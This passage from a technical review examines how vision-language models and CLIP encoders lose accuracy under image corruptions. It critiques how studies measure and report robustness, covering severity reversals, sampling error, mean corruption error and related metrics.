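A curve can also flatten because accuracy has little room left to fall. Enlarging the MMMU-Pro images by interpolation lowered Gemma's accuracy by 9.6 points at mid severity and 9.9 at high. Gemma scored only 10.8 points higher with clean images than with none, so the mid setting had already removed most of the images' benefit. The flattening therefore reflects a limit of the test and is weak evidence of how Gemma handles stronger distortion.

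### Glass blur and darkening

Saxena and colleagues found that low-severity glass blur lowered nine models' MMBench scores by an average of 8.1 points, while high-severity darkening lowered them by 1.6. The darkened images look much worse to a person, so the researchers conclude that how severe a corruption looks only weakly predicts how difficult it is for a model.

The figure for darkening may be slightly off. A separate table lists a 4.0-point loss for the Qwen family under high-severity "brightness", but only about 3.1% of those models' answers changed from right to wrong under that setting, and the net loss can't exceed that share. One of the tables must contain an error or refer to a different setting. The ordering is probably right, because even a 4.0-point loss would be well below the 7.0 points the same models lost under low-severity glass blur.

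This comparison is consistent with accuracy falling as severity rises, because "low" and "high" are positions on two unrelated scales. Darkening with a factor of 0.1, if it multiplies every pixel value, leaves each edge in place and keeps about 26 of the 256 brightness levels, while glass blur moves pixels around. The result is a good reason not to treat every "low" setting as harmless, but it isn't evidence about whether more darkening is worse than less.

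Under glass blur, accuracy was higher at high severity than at low severity. The accuracy loss shrank from 7.0 points at low severity to 4.1 at high severity for Qwen, from 9.8 to 7.1 for InternVL, from 10.7 to 5.5 for Gemma and from about 6.9 to 6.1 for Molmo. These four results aren't independent, because all the models answered the same questions about the same corrupted images, but a pattern this consistent is unlikely to be due to chance.

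The reversal in accuracy more likely comes from how glass blur works. Glass blur usually blurs the picture a little, swaps neighboring pixels at random, and blurs again. Saxena and colleagues list only one setting for it, the width of the blur, which rises from 0.5 to 1.3. If the swapping stays the same, a wider blur makes neighboring pixels more alike before the swap and smooths away more of the jagged edges afterwards. The "high" image would then be blurrier but less scrambled. The reversal is real, but it may occur because the severity scale measures blur while scrambling causes most of the accuracy loss.

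### Counting the reversals

Saxena and colleagues use two measures to find out how common such reversals are. Both start from the accuracy losses of one model under one corruption, $\Delta_{\text{low}}$, $\Delta_{\text{mid}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{high}}$. A violation occurs if

$$\Delta_{\text{low}}>\Delta_{\text{mid}}\quad\text{or}\quad\Delta_{\text{mid}}>\Delta_{\text{high}}$$

The text of the paper says that ties don't count as violations, although a table caption implies that they do.

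The other measure is Spearman's rank correlation $\rho$ between the severity level and the loss. With three levels and no ties, it can take only four values. It is 1 if the losses rise with severity, 0.5 if one pair of neighbors in that order is swapped, −1 if the order is reversed, and −0.5 for the two remaining orders.

| Question set | Violation rate | Mean $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|
| MMBench | 30.2% | 0.71 |
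| MMMU-Pro | 56.1% | 0.34 |

Nine models and 42 corruptions give 378 series on each benchmark. About 114 of these contain a violation on MMBench, and about 212 do on MMMU-Pro. Glass blur can account for at most nine violating series on each benchmark, one per model.

The MMMU-Pro results could arise even if no model does systematically better on worse images. If a corruption had no effect at any level, its three losses would differ only by chance. Five of the six possible orders are violations, so the expected violation rate would be 83%, with a mean $\rho$ of 0. If two-thirds of the MMMU-Pro series were in random order and the rest in perfect order, the expected violation rate would be 56% and the mean $\rho$ would be 0.33, ignoring ties. These are almost exactly the reported values.

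By the same reasoning, about 36% of the MMBench series would be in random order, and the mean $\rho$ would be 0.64. The reported mean is higher, at 0.71, so the violations in MMBench are milder than random shuffling would produce.

### Sampling error

Random order is plausible because many of the losses are smaller than the uncertainty in them. If a model's true accuracy is $p$, the standard error of its score on $n$ questions is

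$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The standard error is about 1.1 points for an accuracy of 88% on 869 questions, and 2.1 points for 35% on 532. The MMMU-Pro scores may be based on fewer than 532 questions. Two of the nine published clean accuracies, 31.5% and 40.7%, do not match any whole number of correct answers out of 532, even after rounding, but all nine are possible with 324 questions. With 324 questions, the standard error for an accuracy of 35% is 2.6 points.

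Comparing clean and corrupted scores on the same questions is more precise than these figures suggest. Most questions are either easy enough to get right both times or hard enough to get wrong both times, and these cancel out of the difference. Only the answers that change matter. If $f_+$ is the share that go from right to wrong and $f_-$ the share that go from wrong to right, the loss is $f_+-f_-$, and its standard error is

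$$\sqrt{\frac{f_++f_--(f_+-f_-)^2}{n}}$$

At low severity on MMBench, $f_+$ averages 1.79% and $f_-$ averages 1.05%, which gives a paired standard error of about 0.6 percentage points for the change in accuracy. With two independent samples of the same size, the standard error would be about 1.5 points. On MMMU-Pro, the paired standard error is about 1.1 points with 324 questions, or 0.9 points with 532.

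The measurements are precise enough to confirm large effects but not to rank small ones. Qwen3-VL-8B lost 8.2 points under low glass blur, with a standard error of about 1.2. The average low-severity loss on MMBench was 0.7 points, only about one standard error, so for many corruptions, whether "low" or "mid" looks worse depends on a few questions.

Saxena and colleagues fix the random seeds and the models decode deterministically, so a second run would give the same score. They argue that their violations therefore "reflect true model behavior rather than sampling variance", but the scores still contain sampling error from the choice of these 869 questions. Each question also has only one random draw of noise or cloud at each severity level.

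Confidence intervals for the difference between two levels would resolve many of these cases, but calculating them requires the answers to each question at both levels. Repeating the test with several seeds would show how much the results depend on the random draw. When the largest effect is picked from 133 conditions, part of its size is probably due to luck. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) addresses this with a separate confirmation stage. It tests GLM-5.3, a language model connected to an image encoder, on 1,730 MMMU-Pro questions. It uses 180 of them to select two severe corruption levels and the other 1,550 to measure their effect, with confidence intervals widened to account for testing two levels.

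### Snow, and accuracy gains on corrupted images

Image captioning shows another reversal. In *VisMoDAI*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present a tool for inspecting how models behave under corruption and try it on BLIP-2 with photographs from COCO, a large captioned collection. They score the model's captions by their overlap with human-written ones. Under snow, the scores were worst at level 4 and partly recovered at level 5. Under contrast loss, they stayed fairly stable up to level 2 and fell at level 3, where CIDEr, one of the overlap scores, went from 1.325 to 1.290.

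The snow result is suggestive, but it comes from one model and has no error bars. BLEU-1, which measures single-word overlap, was 0.709 at level 4. The same model scored 0.693 on a separate test set of 1,000 images with level 4 snow, so the score depends somewhat on the choice of images. As with fog, several settings of the snow function change between levels, and level 5 doesn't necessarily hide more of the subject than level 4. A caption can also become less accurate in one respect while keeping its overlap score, so the recovery may not extend to naming objects.

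Xing and colleagues found cases where corrupted images gave better results than clean ones. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 23.3% of questions correctly with clean images on MathVista, a set of mathematical problems with pictures. With noise, motion blur, defocus blur, snow or fog added, it scored between 24.1% and 24.8%, an average gain of 1.1 points.

All five gains are measured against the same clean score, so if that score happened to be a point too low, all five corruptions would appear to help. On MathVista's usual split of 1,000 questions, a score near 24% has a standard error of about 1.3 points. LLaVA-1.6's rise from 26.5% to 30.7% in fog is harder to attribute to chance, but its score fell to 25.2% under motion blur.

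The gains also depend on the task and the model. On TextVQA, which requires reading text in images, motion blur lowered LLaVA-1.5's score from 58.2% to 54.3%. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which started out much better at MathVista, scored 61.6% on it both with clean images and in fog, and lost 4 to 9 points under the other four corruptions. Xing and colleagues suggest that corruption can help a model concentrate on the relevant part of an image, and they found that LLaVA-1.5's attention became more concentrated as severity rose. This is consistent with their explanation but doesn't show that the narrower attention produced the correct answers.

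In the study by Saxena and colleagues, Qwen3-VL-4B did better on MMMU-Pro in 74% of the 133 altered conditions than with clean images. Its average gain was only about half a point, or one or two questions out of 324. Because every condition is compared with the same clean score, a clean run that scored slightly low by chance would be enough to produce this result.

### Which models these results cover

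The evidence is thinner for proprietary models, whose weights are not public. Saxena and colleagues expanded their test to 15 models from five families, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, for the ICML 2026 version of their paper. The main results stayed the same, with accuracy falling by about 8 points under low-severity glass blur and by up to 34 under the most damaging distortion. *BRUCE* (2026) tests models including GPT-4.1, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7 on science questions with increasingly severe corruption. It describes GPT-4.1 as capable but fragile under spatial changes, and finds that Claude Opus 4.7 stayed fairly competitive on one set of chemistry questions despite poor robustness. It summarizes each model by its average and maximum degradation, which can't show whether accuracy fell with each increase in severity.

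None of these proprietary models was its maker's strongest as of December 2026. The losses reported above for each severity level come from CLIP encoders and from open-weight models with at most 30 billion parameters. Larger models may lose less at each level, but the results so far are not enough to predict reliably how their accuracy would change as severity rises. Within the Qwen3-VL family, the average loss on MMBench barely changed with model size. On MMMU-Pro, it was greater for larger models, perhaps because they gained more from the images in the first place.

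## How the gap between clean and corrupted accuracy is reported

A corruption test measures a model's accuracy on clean images and under dozens of corrupted conditions, and researchers usually condense the results into a single number per model. There are about ten common ways to do this, and the choice can change which of two models appears more robust. The accuracies below are invented examples for two models answering questions with four options.

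| Model | Clean | Fog | Rain | Motion blur | Contrast loss | Mean of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 75% | 70% | 65% | 30% | 60% |
| B | 60% | 50% | 48% | 46% | 40% | 46% |

Let $a$ be a model's clean accuracy, $a_c$ its accuracy under corruption $c$, and $a'$ the mean of $a_c$ over all corruptions. Let $g$ be the accuracy of random guessing, here 25%, and $n$ the model's accuracy with the image removed, say 40% for model A and 30% for model B. Here $n$ is higher than $g$ because some questions can be answered from the text alone.

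| Measure | Formula | A | B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean corrupted accuracy | $a'$ | 60% | 46% | A |
| Drop in percentage points | $a-a'$ | 20 | 14 | B |
| Share of clean accuracy retained | $a'/a$ | 75.0% | 76.7% | B |
| Share retained above chance | $(a'-g)/(a-g)$ | 63.6% | 60.0% | A |
| Drop divided by visual gain | $(a-a')/(a-n)$ | 50.0% | 46.7% | B |
| Worst-case drop | $\max_c(a-a_c)$ | 50 | 20 | B |
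| Severe-failure rate | Share of corruptions with $a-a_c>0.1a$ | 75% | 100% | A |

### Accuracy, drop and share retained

Mean corrupted accuracy is the natural figure to use when choosing a model for corrupted images if the reason for its accuracy doesn't matter. It is a misleading measure of robustness because much of it comes from clean accuracy. The mean can also hide a sharp drop in accuracy under one type of corruption. Model A is barely better than guessing under contrast loss, so model B is the better choice wherever contrast loss is the usual problem.

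The drop in percentage points estimates how much accuracy a user can expect to lose when conditions get worse. It tends to be larger for accurate models because they have more accuracy to lose, and a model that always guesses at random has a drop of zero. Dividing the drop by clean accuracy corrects for only part of this, since the guessing model still retains 100% of its accuracy.

Subtracting chance first gives a figure with a simple interpretation. Suppose corruption makes a share $q$ of the images unreadable, whether or not the model knew the answer, and the model guesses on those. Then

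$$a'=(1-q)\,a+q\,g,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{a'-g}{a-g}=1-q$$

$q$ is 36.4% for A and 40% for B. By this measure, the corruptions harmed B more, and B's drop is smaller only because it had less accuracy to lose. $q$ is a rough guide, because real corruptions can leave an image partly readable, and models often favor one option when an image is unreadable.

The same reversal occurs in published results. Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Corruption Robustness of LVLMs*, tested 13 generative models on the 849 questions of Bench-C. Qwen2.5-VL had the highest clean accuracy, 66.7%, and lost 11.5 points, the most of any model. Emu3-Chat had the lowest, 35.2%, and lost 4.1 points. Sui and colleagues conclude that more accurate models tend to be more fragile. But if chance is about 25%, Qwen2.5-VL kept roughly 72% of its accuracy above chance and Emu3-Chat roughly 60%. Qwen2.5-VL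 keeps the larger share whenever chance is above about 18%, as it is for questions with up to five options.

Open-ended questions have no single chance level, because a model can guess the answers to about half of yes-or-no questions but to few questions that ask for a number. In *Visual Robustness Benchmark for Visual Question Answering (VQA)*, Ishmam, Tashdeed and colleagues (2024) asked six models 16,000 questions about 3,000 photographs under 14 corruptions. LLaVA-13B had the highest mean accuracy on corrupted images, 72.5%, down from 79.8% on clean images, a relative loss of 9.2%. The much smaller ViLT had the smallest relative loss, 7.8%, falling from 71.3% to 65.7%.

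Ishmam and colleagues also measure the growth in error at level 1, $(E_1-E_0)/E_0$, where $E_0$ is the clean error. For the same loss in points, a more accurate model scores worse on this measure because its clean error is smaller, although they argue that dividing by the clean error removes the influence of clean accuracy. LLaVA-13B lost 3.9 points at level 1 and ViLT lost 1.6, a ratio of about 2.5, but their scores on this measure are 0.195 and 0.053, a ratio of nearly 4.

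One overall index combines five such measures with adjustable weights. ViLT ranks first when the weights are equal, but LLaVA-13B ranks first when average error gets 60% of the weight.

### Mean corruption error and its reference model

Mean corruption error (mCE) compares a model's errors with those of a reference model. Hendrycks and Dietterich add up the error $E_{s,c}$ over the five severity levels of each corruption, divide by the same sum for the reference, and average over the corruptions:

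$$\mathrm{CE}_c=\frac{\sum_{s}E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s}E^{\mathrm{ref}}_{s,c}},\qquad \mathrm{mCE}=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c}\mathrm{CE}_c$$

Relative mCE counts only the error that corruption adds:

$$\mathrm{Relative\ CE}_c=\frac{\sum_{s}(E_{s,c}-E_{\mathrm{clean}})}{\sum_{s}(E^{\mathrm{ref}}_{s,c}-E^{\mathrm{ref}}_{\mathrm{clean}})}$$

Both mCE and relative mCE are usually reported as percentages, with the reference model scoring 100 and lower scores being better. With B as the reference, A has an mCE of 72.3 and a relative mCE of 122.6. A makes fewer errors than B on corrupted images, but corruption raises A's error rate more than B's.

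ResNet-50 and AlexNet show the same pattern. Hendrycks and Dietterich list AlexNet's error for each corruption, which makes it possible to convert the scores back into approximate accuracies:

| | AlexNet | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 56.5% | 76.1% |
| Mean corrupted accuracy | 21.1% | 39.0% |
| Drop in points | 35.4 | 37.1 |
| Share retained | 37% | 51% |
| mCE | 100 | 76.7 |
| Relative mCE | 100 | 105.0 |

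Their conclusion that robustness had barely changed between the two networks therefore depends on measuring the gap in percentage points. As a share of clean accuracy, ResNet-50 lost about half and AlexNet nearly two-thirds. Random guessing scores 0.1% on this test, so correcting for it would hardly change these shares. For some corruptions, AlexNet's accuracy also could hardly have fallen further. Under impulse noise, for example, it averaged only 7.7%. The relative mCE values are accurate, but they are weak evidence that ResNet-50 was no better than AlexNet at coping with corruption.

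Any reference model puts the scores on a common scale, and Hendrycks and Dietterich write that "any baseline will do", even one that is always wrong. But the choice of reference affects how much each corruption counts toward a model's mean corruption error (mCE). AlexNet's average error is 56.5% for brightness and 92.3% for impulse noise, so when it is the reference, one point of error on brightened images changes mCE 1.6 times as much as one point on images with impulse noise.

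Relative mCE depends even more on the reference, because the added errors in the denominator can be very small. In the worked example, A's relative mCE is 122.6 with B as the reference, and B's is 113.3 with A as the reference, so each model looks less robust than the one it is compared with. This happens because B's drop in fog is twice A's, while A's drop under contrast loss is two and a half times B's, and an average of ratios gives the large ratios more weight. If the published table used ResNet-50 as the reference, AlexNet's relative mCE would be about 99, and its advantage would shrink from 5% to less than 1%.

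Saxena and colleagues calculate mCE with the least accurate model on each question set as the reference, which is Gemma 3 12B on MMBench and Molmo2-8B on MMMU-Pro. Scores from the two sets are therefore not comparable, and Qwen3-VL-30B's 62.9 on MMBench and 89.0 on MMMU-Pro don't show that it was less robust to corruption on MMMU-Pro. Molmo2-8B gets 68.8% of the clean MMMU-Pro questions wrong and every other model gets at least 58% wrong, so error ratios on that set can't fall far below 100.

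### Dividing the drop by the visual gain

Saxena and colleagues report relative corruption error, which is the accuracy lost to corruption divided by the model's visual gain. Visual gain is the model's clean accuracy minus its accuracy on the same questions with the image removed. At 100%, the corrupted image is no more use to the model than no image, and above 100%, the model would have done better without it. This measure suits question sets that a model can partly answer from the text alone, where random guessing is too low a baseline.

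The table below shows their scores for nine models. The second column gives each model's error on clean images only, as a percentage of Gemma's, calculated from their published accuracies.

| Model | Clean error against Gemma's, MMBench | mCE, MMBench | Drop ÷ visual gain, MMBench | mCE, MMMU-Pro | Drop ÷ visual gain, MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 63.3 | 62.9 | 3.5% | 89.0 | 12.1% |
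| Qwen3-VL-8B | 66.7 | 70.8 | 5.2% | 95.0 | 4.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 78.9 | 77.5 | 3.9% | 98.9 | −6.8% |
| Molmo2-8B | 78.9 | 78.2 | 4.4% | 100.0 | 1.0% |
| Molmo2-4B | 78.2 | 79.2 | 5.5% | 100.0 | 4.9% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 74.1 | 81.2 | 6.5% | 89.1 | 16.5% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 91.2 | 92.0 | 6.0% | 85.0 | 5.2% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 93.2 | 98.3 | 7.7% | 93.1 | 11.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 6.4% | 101.1 | 24.2% |

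On MMBench, mCE is close to the ratio of the model's clean error to the baseline's for every model except InternVL3.5-8B, where it is seven points higher. The average corruption on MMBench adds only two or three points to a clean error of 9% to 15%, so mCE mostly reflects clean accuracy. It is more informative on ImageNet-C, where corruption added 37 points to ResNet-50's error.

Rankings by mCE and by the adjusted drop differ most on MMMU-Pro. Qwen3-VL-4B ranks sixth by mCE but first by the adjusted drop, and InternVL3.5-8B ranks third by mCE but second to last by the adjusted drop. Saxena and colleagues write that the InternVL3.5 models do better on the adjusted drop than on mCE, but on MMBench these models hold three of the bottom four places.

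The adjusted drop is unreliable when the visual gain is small. Qwen3-VL-4B gains 7.1 points from the images on MMMU-Pro. If removing the images switches a quarter of its answers between right and wrong, the standard error of that gain is a little over 2 points on 532 questions. A one-point drop could then be about 11% to 20% of the true gain, within one standard error, even before counting the uncertainty in the drop. Saxena and colleagues call two corruptions "truly adversarial" because they lowered this model's accuracy by more than its visual gain, but the drop was 7.4 points against a gain of 7.1, a difference of one or two questions.

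### Effective robustness

Instead of dividing by clean accuracy, it is possible to ask what corrupted accuracy one would expect from a model with that clean accuracy. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, call the excess over this expectation effective robustness:

$$\rho=a'-\beta(a)$$

The baseline $\beta$ comes from a line through the results of ordinary models. Taori and colleagues used 78 networks trained on ImageNet with no special measures for robustness. They fitted the line on a logit scale, where $\operatorname{logit}(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, so it never predicts an accuracy below 0% or above 100%:

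$$\operatorname{logit}\beta(a)=w\operatorname{logit}(a)+b$$

A model on the line has an effective robustness of zero.

Effective robustness depends on which ordinary models are used to fit the line. Suppose ordinary models with 80% clean accuracy average 58% under corruption, and those with 60% clean accuracy average 42%. Model A then has an effective robustness of 2 points and model B has 4. If another group of ordinary models averages 55% and 47% at the same clean accuracies, A has 5 points and B has −1.

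The choice of baseline affects how robust CLIP appears. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) uses standard ImageNet models as the baseline for multimodal ones. Those standard models were trained on photographs much like the clean test images, which raises their clean accuracy. A zero-shot model lacks that advantage, so it can score above the baseline trend without being unusually accurate on shifted images. Even different versions of CLIP may need different baselines. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) found that versions trained on LAION and WIT, two collections of web images, follow distinct trends on visual factors such as shape and pattern.

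Taori and colleagues fitted their lines to natural shifts, and they warn that accuracy under other shifts may follow different trends or depend on a network's architecture as well as its clean accuracy. ImageNet-C results suggest that this happens with corruptions. DenseNet-121 has a higher clean error than ResNet-50 (25.6% against 23.9%) but a lower mCE (73.4 against 76.7).

A model can have high effective robustness and still be less accurate on shifted data than the model it came from. Taori and colleagues therefore add a second measure, relative robustness, which is the change in shifted accuracy that a technique causes. (It is unrelated to relative mCE.) One of their tests scores each network on the worst of several nearly identical video frames. Networks trained to resist adversarial attacks were on average 6.7 points more accurate than expected from their accuracy on the original frames,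 but those built on ResNet-50 were 8.5 points less accurate on the worst frames than an ordinary ResNet-50. The training had lowered their accuracy on the original frames, which also lowered the accuracy expected on the worst frames.

### Worst-case drop and severe-failure rate

Averages do little to show whether any likely corruption will make a model useless. Saxena and colleagues also report the largest drop among their 133 conditions and the severe-failure rate, which is the share of conditions in which a model loses more than a tenth of its clean accuracy. These two measures can rank models differently. On MMBench, Molmo2-8B had the largest worst-case drop of the nine models, 33.9 points, but its severe-failure rate of 4.5% was among the lowest.

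The worst case is a single condition and doesn't reflect how often that condition occurs in use. The severe-failure rate depends on which conditions the designers included, so adding harmless color changes to the suite would lower every model's rate. Its threshold also rises with clean accuracy. Gemma has to lose 8.5 points on MMBench to count as failing severely, but only 3.3 on MMMU-Pro, where its clean accuracy is 33.0%. Its severe-failure rate is higher on MMMU-Pro than on MMBench (27.1% versus 8.3%), even though its worst drop is much smaller there (9.9 points versus 32.1).

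### Errors in the clean score, and measures that leave it out

A faulty clean score distorts every drop calculated from it, and the study by Ishmam and colleagues may contain one. PNP, a system that chains a captioning model to a question-answering model, had a clean error of 35.2%. Under the mildest JPEG compression its error was 57.2%, while the error of the other five models changed by about two points at most. PNP's error was between 57% and 60% at level 1 of all 14 corruptions, and the strongest JPEG compression raised it only to 59.0%. Corruption alone is unlikely to add about 22 points or more at its mildest level and almost nothing further as JPEG compression gets stronger. The clean run more likely differed in some other way, such as the prompt or the scoring. If so, PNP's relative loss of 31%, by far the highest of the six models, is weak evidence about its robustness.

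*Robust-LLaVA* measures the drop from level 1 to level 5 as a share of the level 1 score:

$$\frac{S_1-S_5}{S_1}\times 100$$

Here $S$ is the CIDEr caption score. With its usual CLIP encoder, LLaVA's score fell by 14.5% in fog and 31.2% under contrast loss. With an encoder trained to resist attacks, it fell by 56.7% in fog and 95.7% under contrast loss.

This measure shows how quickly a model gets worse within the range of the test, but it omits any loss between the clean image and level 1, where ImageNet-C's contrast function has already removed 60% of the contrast. A model that failed completely at level 1 and stayed there would appear to lose almost nothing. For accuracy under contrast loss in the study by Ishmam and colleagues, the formula gives a loss of 15% for PNP and 39% for ViLT. Measured from the clean images, the losses are 44% for PNP and 39% for ViLT. The measure therefore can't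 replace a clean score, although a large difference between the two figures can reveal that the clean score is faulty.

### Answers that change in both directions

Overall accuracy can stay the same while many answers change. Under level 1 elastic distortion, Falcon2-VLM got 66 Bench-C questions wrong that it had got right on clean images, and 69 right that it had got wrong on clean images. Its accuracy rose by 0.4 points, but 16% of its answers switched between right and wrong. On MMMU-Pro, Saxena and colleagues found that low-severity corruptions turned 2.2% of answers wrong and 1.7% right on average, a net loss of under half a point.

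Some of the answers that change from wrong to right under corruption are lucky guesses. If A guesses on the 36.4% of images it can't read, 21.8% of its answers change from right to wrong and 1.8% change from wrong to right. For B the figures are 18.0% and 4.0%. B gains more from lucky guesses because it had more wrong answers on the clean images, and this makes its drop in accuracy smaller.

Sui and colleagues list 28 cases in which a level 1 corruption raised a model's accuracy. They regard these gains as accidental, and the counts support that view, since every gain is smaller than 1.5 standard errors. The largest was Falcon2-VLM's under a brightness change, where 40 answers changed from wrong to right and 29 from right to wrong, a net gain of 11 with a standard error of 8.3.

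### The Robustness Alignment Score

A model can also keep its answer and lose confidence in it. To measure this, Sui and colleagues take the probabilities $p_k$ that a model assigns to the $K$ options and calculate two quantities for each question:

$$S=-\frac{1}{\ln K}\sum_k p_k\ln p_k,\qquad C=\big|\mathbf{1}[\text{correct}]-\max_k p_k\big|$$

$S$ is the model's uncertainty, which is 0 when all the probability is on one option and 1 when it is spread evenly. $C$ is the gap between the model's confidence and the outcome, so a confident right answer has a low $C$ and a confident wrong answer a high one. With $\Delta$ for the change from the clean to the corrupted image, and $[x]_+$ for $x$ when it is positive and 0 otherwise, the Robustness Alignment Score is

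$$\mathrm{RAS}=-\Delta C-[\Delta C]_+[-\Delta S]_+-[\Delta S]_+[-\Delta C]_+$$

Higher values are better. The second term penalizes a classifier for becoming more certain while $C$ gets worse, and the third penalizes it for becoming less certain while $C$ improves.

If a model gives the right answer with 90% confidence on a clean image and 50% in fog, its accuracy is unchanged, but $C$ rises from 0.1 to 0.5 and the score is −0.4. The drop in confidence is useful to know about because slightly thicker fog might change the answer. Oddly, though, a low-confidence wrong answer can score better than a low-confidence right one. If the model had instead switched to a wrong answer with 40% confidence, $C$ would have risen only to 0.4, and the score would have been −0.3.

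All 13 models had negative scores, from −0.059 for mPLUG-Owl3 to −0.129 for Qwen2.5-VL. Sui and colleagues write that their score and the change in accuracy are "not highly consistent", but eight of the 13 models have the same rank on both, no model moves more than two places, and the rank correlation is 0.96. The two penalty terms add little to the comparison because together they lower every model's score by 0.019 to 0.029. On this evidence, the score is useful for examining individual questions but adds little to a ranking of models.

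Sui and colleagues also show that the score is more sensitive than accuracy to small changes in severity. This is expected of a measure built on probabilities, and it doesn't show that the extra sensitivity predicts anything a user would notice.

Sui and colleagues then calculate the score separately for questions that a model answered correctly on clean images and for those it answered incorrectly. Corruption, especially blur, mostly lowered the score on the questions answered correctly. On the others, most models scored near or below zero, but Idefics3 improved under every corruption. Sui and colleagues attribute this improvement to instability rather than real recovery. Splitting the questions this way also contributes, because a wrong answer can't become more wrong, and a model that merely loses confidence in it gets a better score.

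The Bench-C paper acknowledges that the benchmark covers only artificial corruptions and multiple-choice questions. Calculating the score also requires the probability the model assigns to each answer option, and makers of proprietary models don't always disclose these probabilities.

### What a report should state

No single measure is enough to show which of two models is more robust, so a report should state clean accuracy and the accuracy for every corruption at every severity level. Readers can then calculate whichever measure suits their purpose, such as the drop in accuracy, the share of clean accuracy retained, the worst case or, if they have results for a reference model, the mean corruption error (mCE). If a report gives only an average over corruptions, readers can't recover the individual results.

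A paper should report chance accuracy alongside multiple-choice results, and accuracy without the image alongside results on questions about images. Every score should come with the number of questions or images, the number of answers that changed from right to wrong under corruption, and the number that changed from wrong to right. Readers can use these counts to calculate the standard error of the drop in accuracy.

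The report should also give the image size, the order of resizing and corruption, file format, software version, prompt, and scoring method. Clean images should go through the same steps as the corrupted ones, except for the corruption.

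## Which kinds of corruption do the most damage

The corruptions that reduce accuracy the most differ from model to model. At ImageNet-C's highest severity level, CLIP loses the most accuracy to noise and glass blur, while recent generative models lose the most to alterations that stretch, smear or displace parts of the picture. Some orderings recur across models. For example, blur usually does more harm than simulated weather.

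### CLIP at the highest severity level

*Mint* (Bao, Deng and He, 2025) tested three CLIP encoders at severity level 5, each on a different test set. The accuracies below, in percent, are for CLIP without the paper's proposed correction method. Those marked ≈ are estimates based on the paper's averages and its results for related methods, and could be off by a point or two.

| Corruption | ViT-L/14, ImageNet-C | ViT-B/16, CIFAR-100-C | ViT-B/32, CIFAR-10-C |
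|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 73.0 | 68.4 | 88.3 |
| Glass blur | 25.3 | 20.2 | 41.4 |
| Gaussian noise | 27.4 | 19.7 | 35.5 |
| Impulse noise | 28.7 | 25.3 | 43.2 |
| Shot noise | 29.4 | 21.4 | 40.0 |
| Elastic distortion | 30.3 | 29.2 | 59.6 |
| Defocus blur | 34.6 | 42.5 | 70.0 |
| Contrast loss | 35.1 | 34.5 | 64.5 |
| Zoom blur | 36.7 | 48.0 | 70.2 |
| Motion blur | 41.0 | 43.1 | 64.5 |
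| JPEG compression | 42.2 | 32.4 | 56.7 |
| Frost | ≈45 | ≈49 | 72.3 |
| Fog | 49.7 | 41.7 | 66.7 |
| Snow | 49.8 | 48.4 | 70.8 |
| Pixelation | 53.5 | 23.9 | 48.2 |
| Brightness | ≈65 | ≈58 | 81.4 |
| Mean of the 15 corruptions | 39.6 | 35.8 | 59.0 |

On ImageNet-C, seven of the fifteen corruptions cut ViT-L/14's accuracy by more than half. Glass blur costs it 47.7 points, while a change in brightness costs about 8. The averages for the four families show which parts of this pattern carry over to the other test sets:

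| Family | ViT-L/14, ImageNet-C | ViT-B/16, CIFAR-100-C | ViT-B/32, CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 28.5 | 22.1 | 39.6 |
| Blur | 34.4 | 38.5 | 61.5 |
| Digital | 40.3 | 30.0 | 57.3 |
| Weather | ≈52 | ≈49 | 72.8 |

Noise does the most damage and weather the least in all three columns. The order of blur and digital corruptions differs between ImageNet-C and the CIFAR sets.

The full rankings of corruptions by damage are almost identical on the two CIFAR sets, with a rank correlation of 0.97, even though the encoders differ. Each has a rank correlation of only about 0.7 with the ImageNet-C ranking. Pixelation accounts for much of the difference, as it is the second mildest corruption on ImageNet-C but the fourth or fifth worst on the CIFAR sets. Leaving it out raises the correlation between ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C from 0.70 to 0.83. A larger image can still show an object's outline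 in coarse blocks, but an image only 32 pixels wide has little detail to lose.

Among contrast loss, motion blur and fog, contrast loss damages both ViT-B/16 and the larger ViT-L/14 most, and fog damages them least. In Maharana and colleagues' results on ImageNet-C, ViT-B/16 keeps 25% of its clean accuracy under contrast loss, 36% under motion blur and 53% in fog. ViT-L/14 keeps 48%, 56% and 68%. Of these three corruptions, the larger encoder helps most with contrast loss, where the smaller one is weakest.

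The clean scores in *Mint* may be slightly high. *Mint* reports 68.4% for ViT-B/16 on CIFAR-100, while Maharana and colleagues report 66.6%, although the two papers agree on the model's average accuracy under corruption. Differently worded class prompts could explain the gap. If the clean scores are too high, the losses would be up to two points too large, but the order of the corruptions would not change.

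### Generative models on MMBench

Saxena and colleagues found a different set of corruptions at the top. These are the points each model family lost on MMBench at high severity:

| Alteration | Qwen3-VL | InternVL3.5 | Molmo2 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upsampling | 28.7 | 30.6 | 33.5 | 32.1 |
| Elastic distortion | 25.3 | 26.3 | 24.7 | 23.4 |
| Zoom blur | 10.9 | 13.4 | 9.7 | 13.2 |
| Solarization | 9.0 | 12.9 | 8.5 | 10.1 |
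| Pixelation | 6.1 | 13.0 | 8.3 | 11.4 |
| Shot noise | 5.1 | 12.4 | 5.6 | 12.9 |
| Downsampling | 4.9 | 9.7 | 6.7 | 8.8 |
| Glass blur | 4.1 | 7.1 | 6.1 | 5.5 |

Upsampling uses interpolation to enlarge the picture, by up to six times at high severity. Elastic distortion warps the picture as if it were printed on rubber, and solarization inverts every pixel above a brightness threshold.

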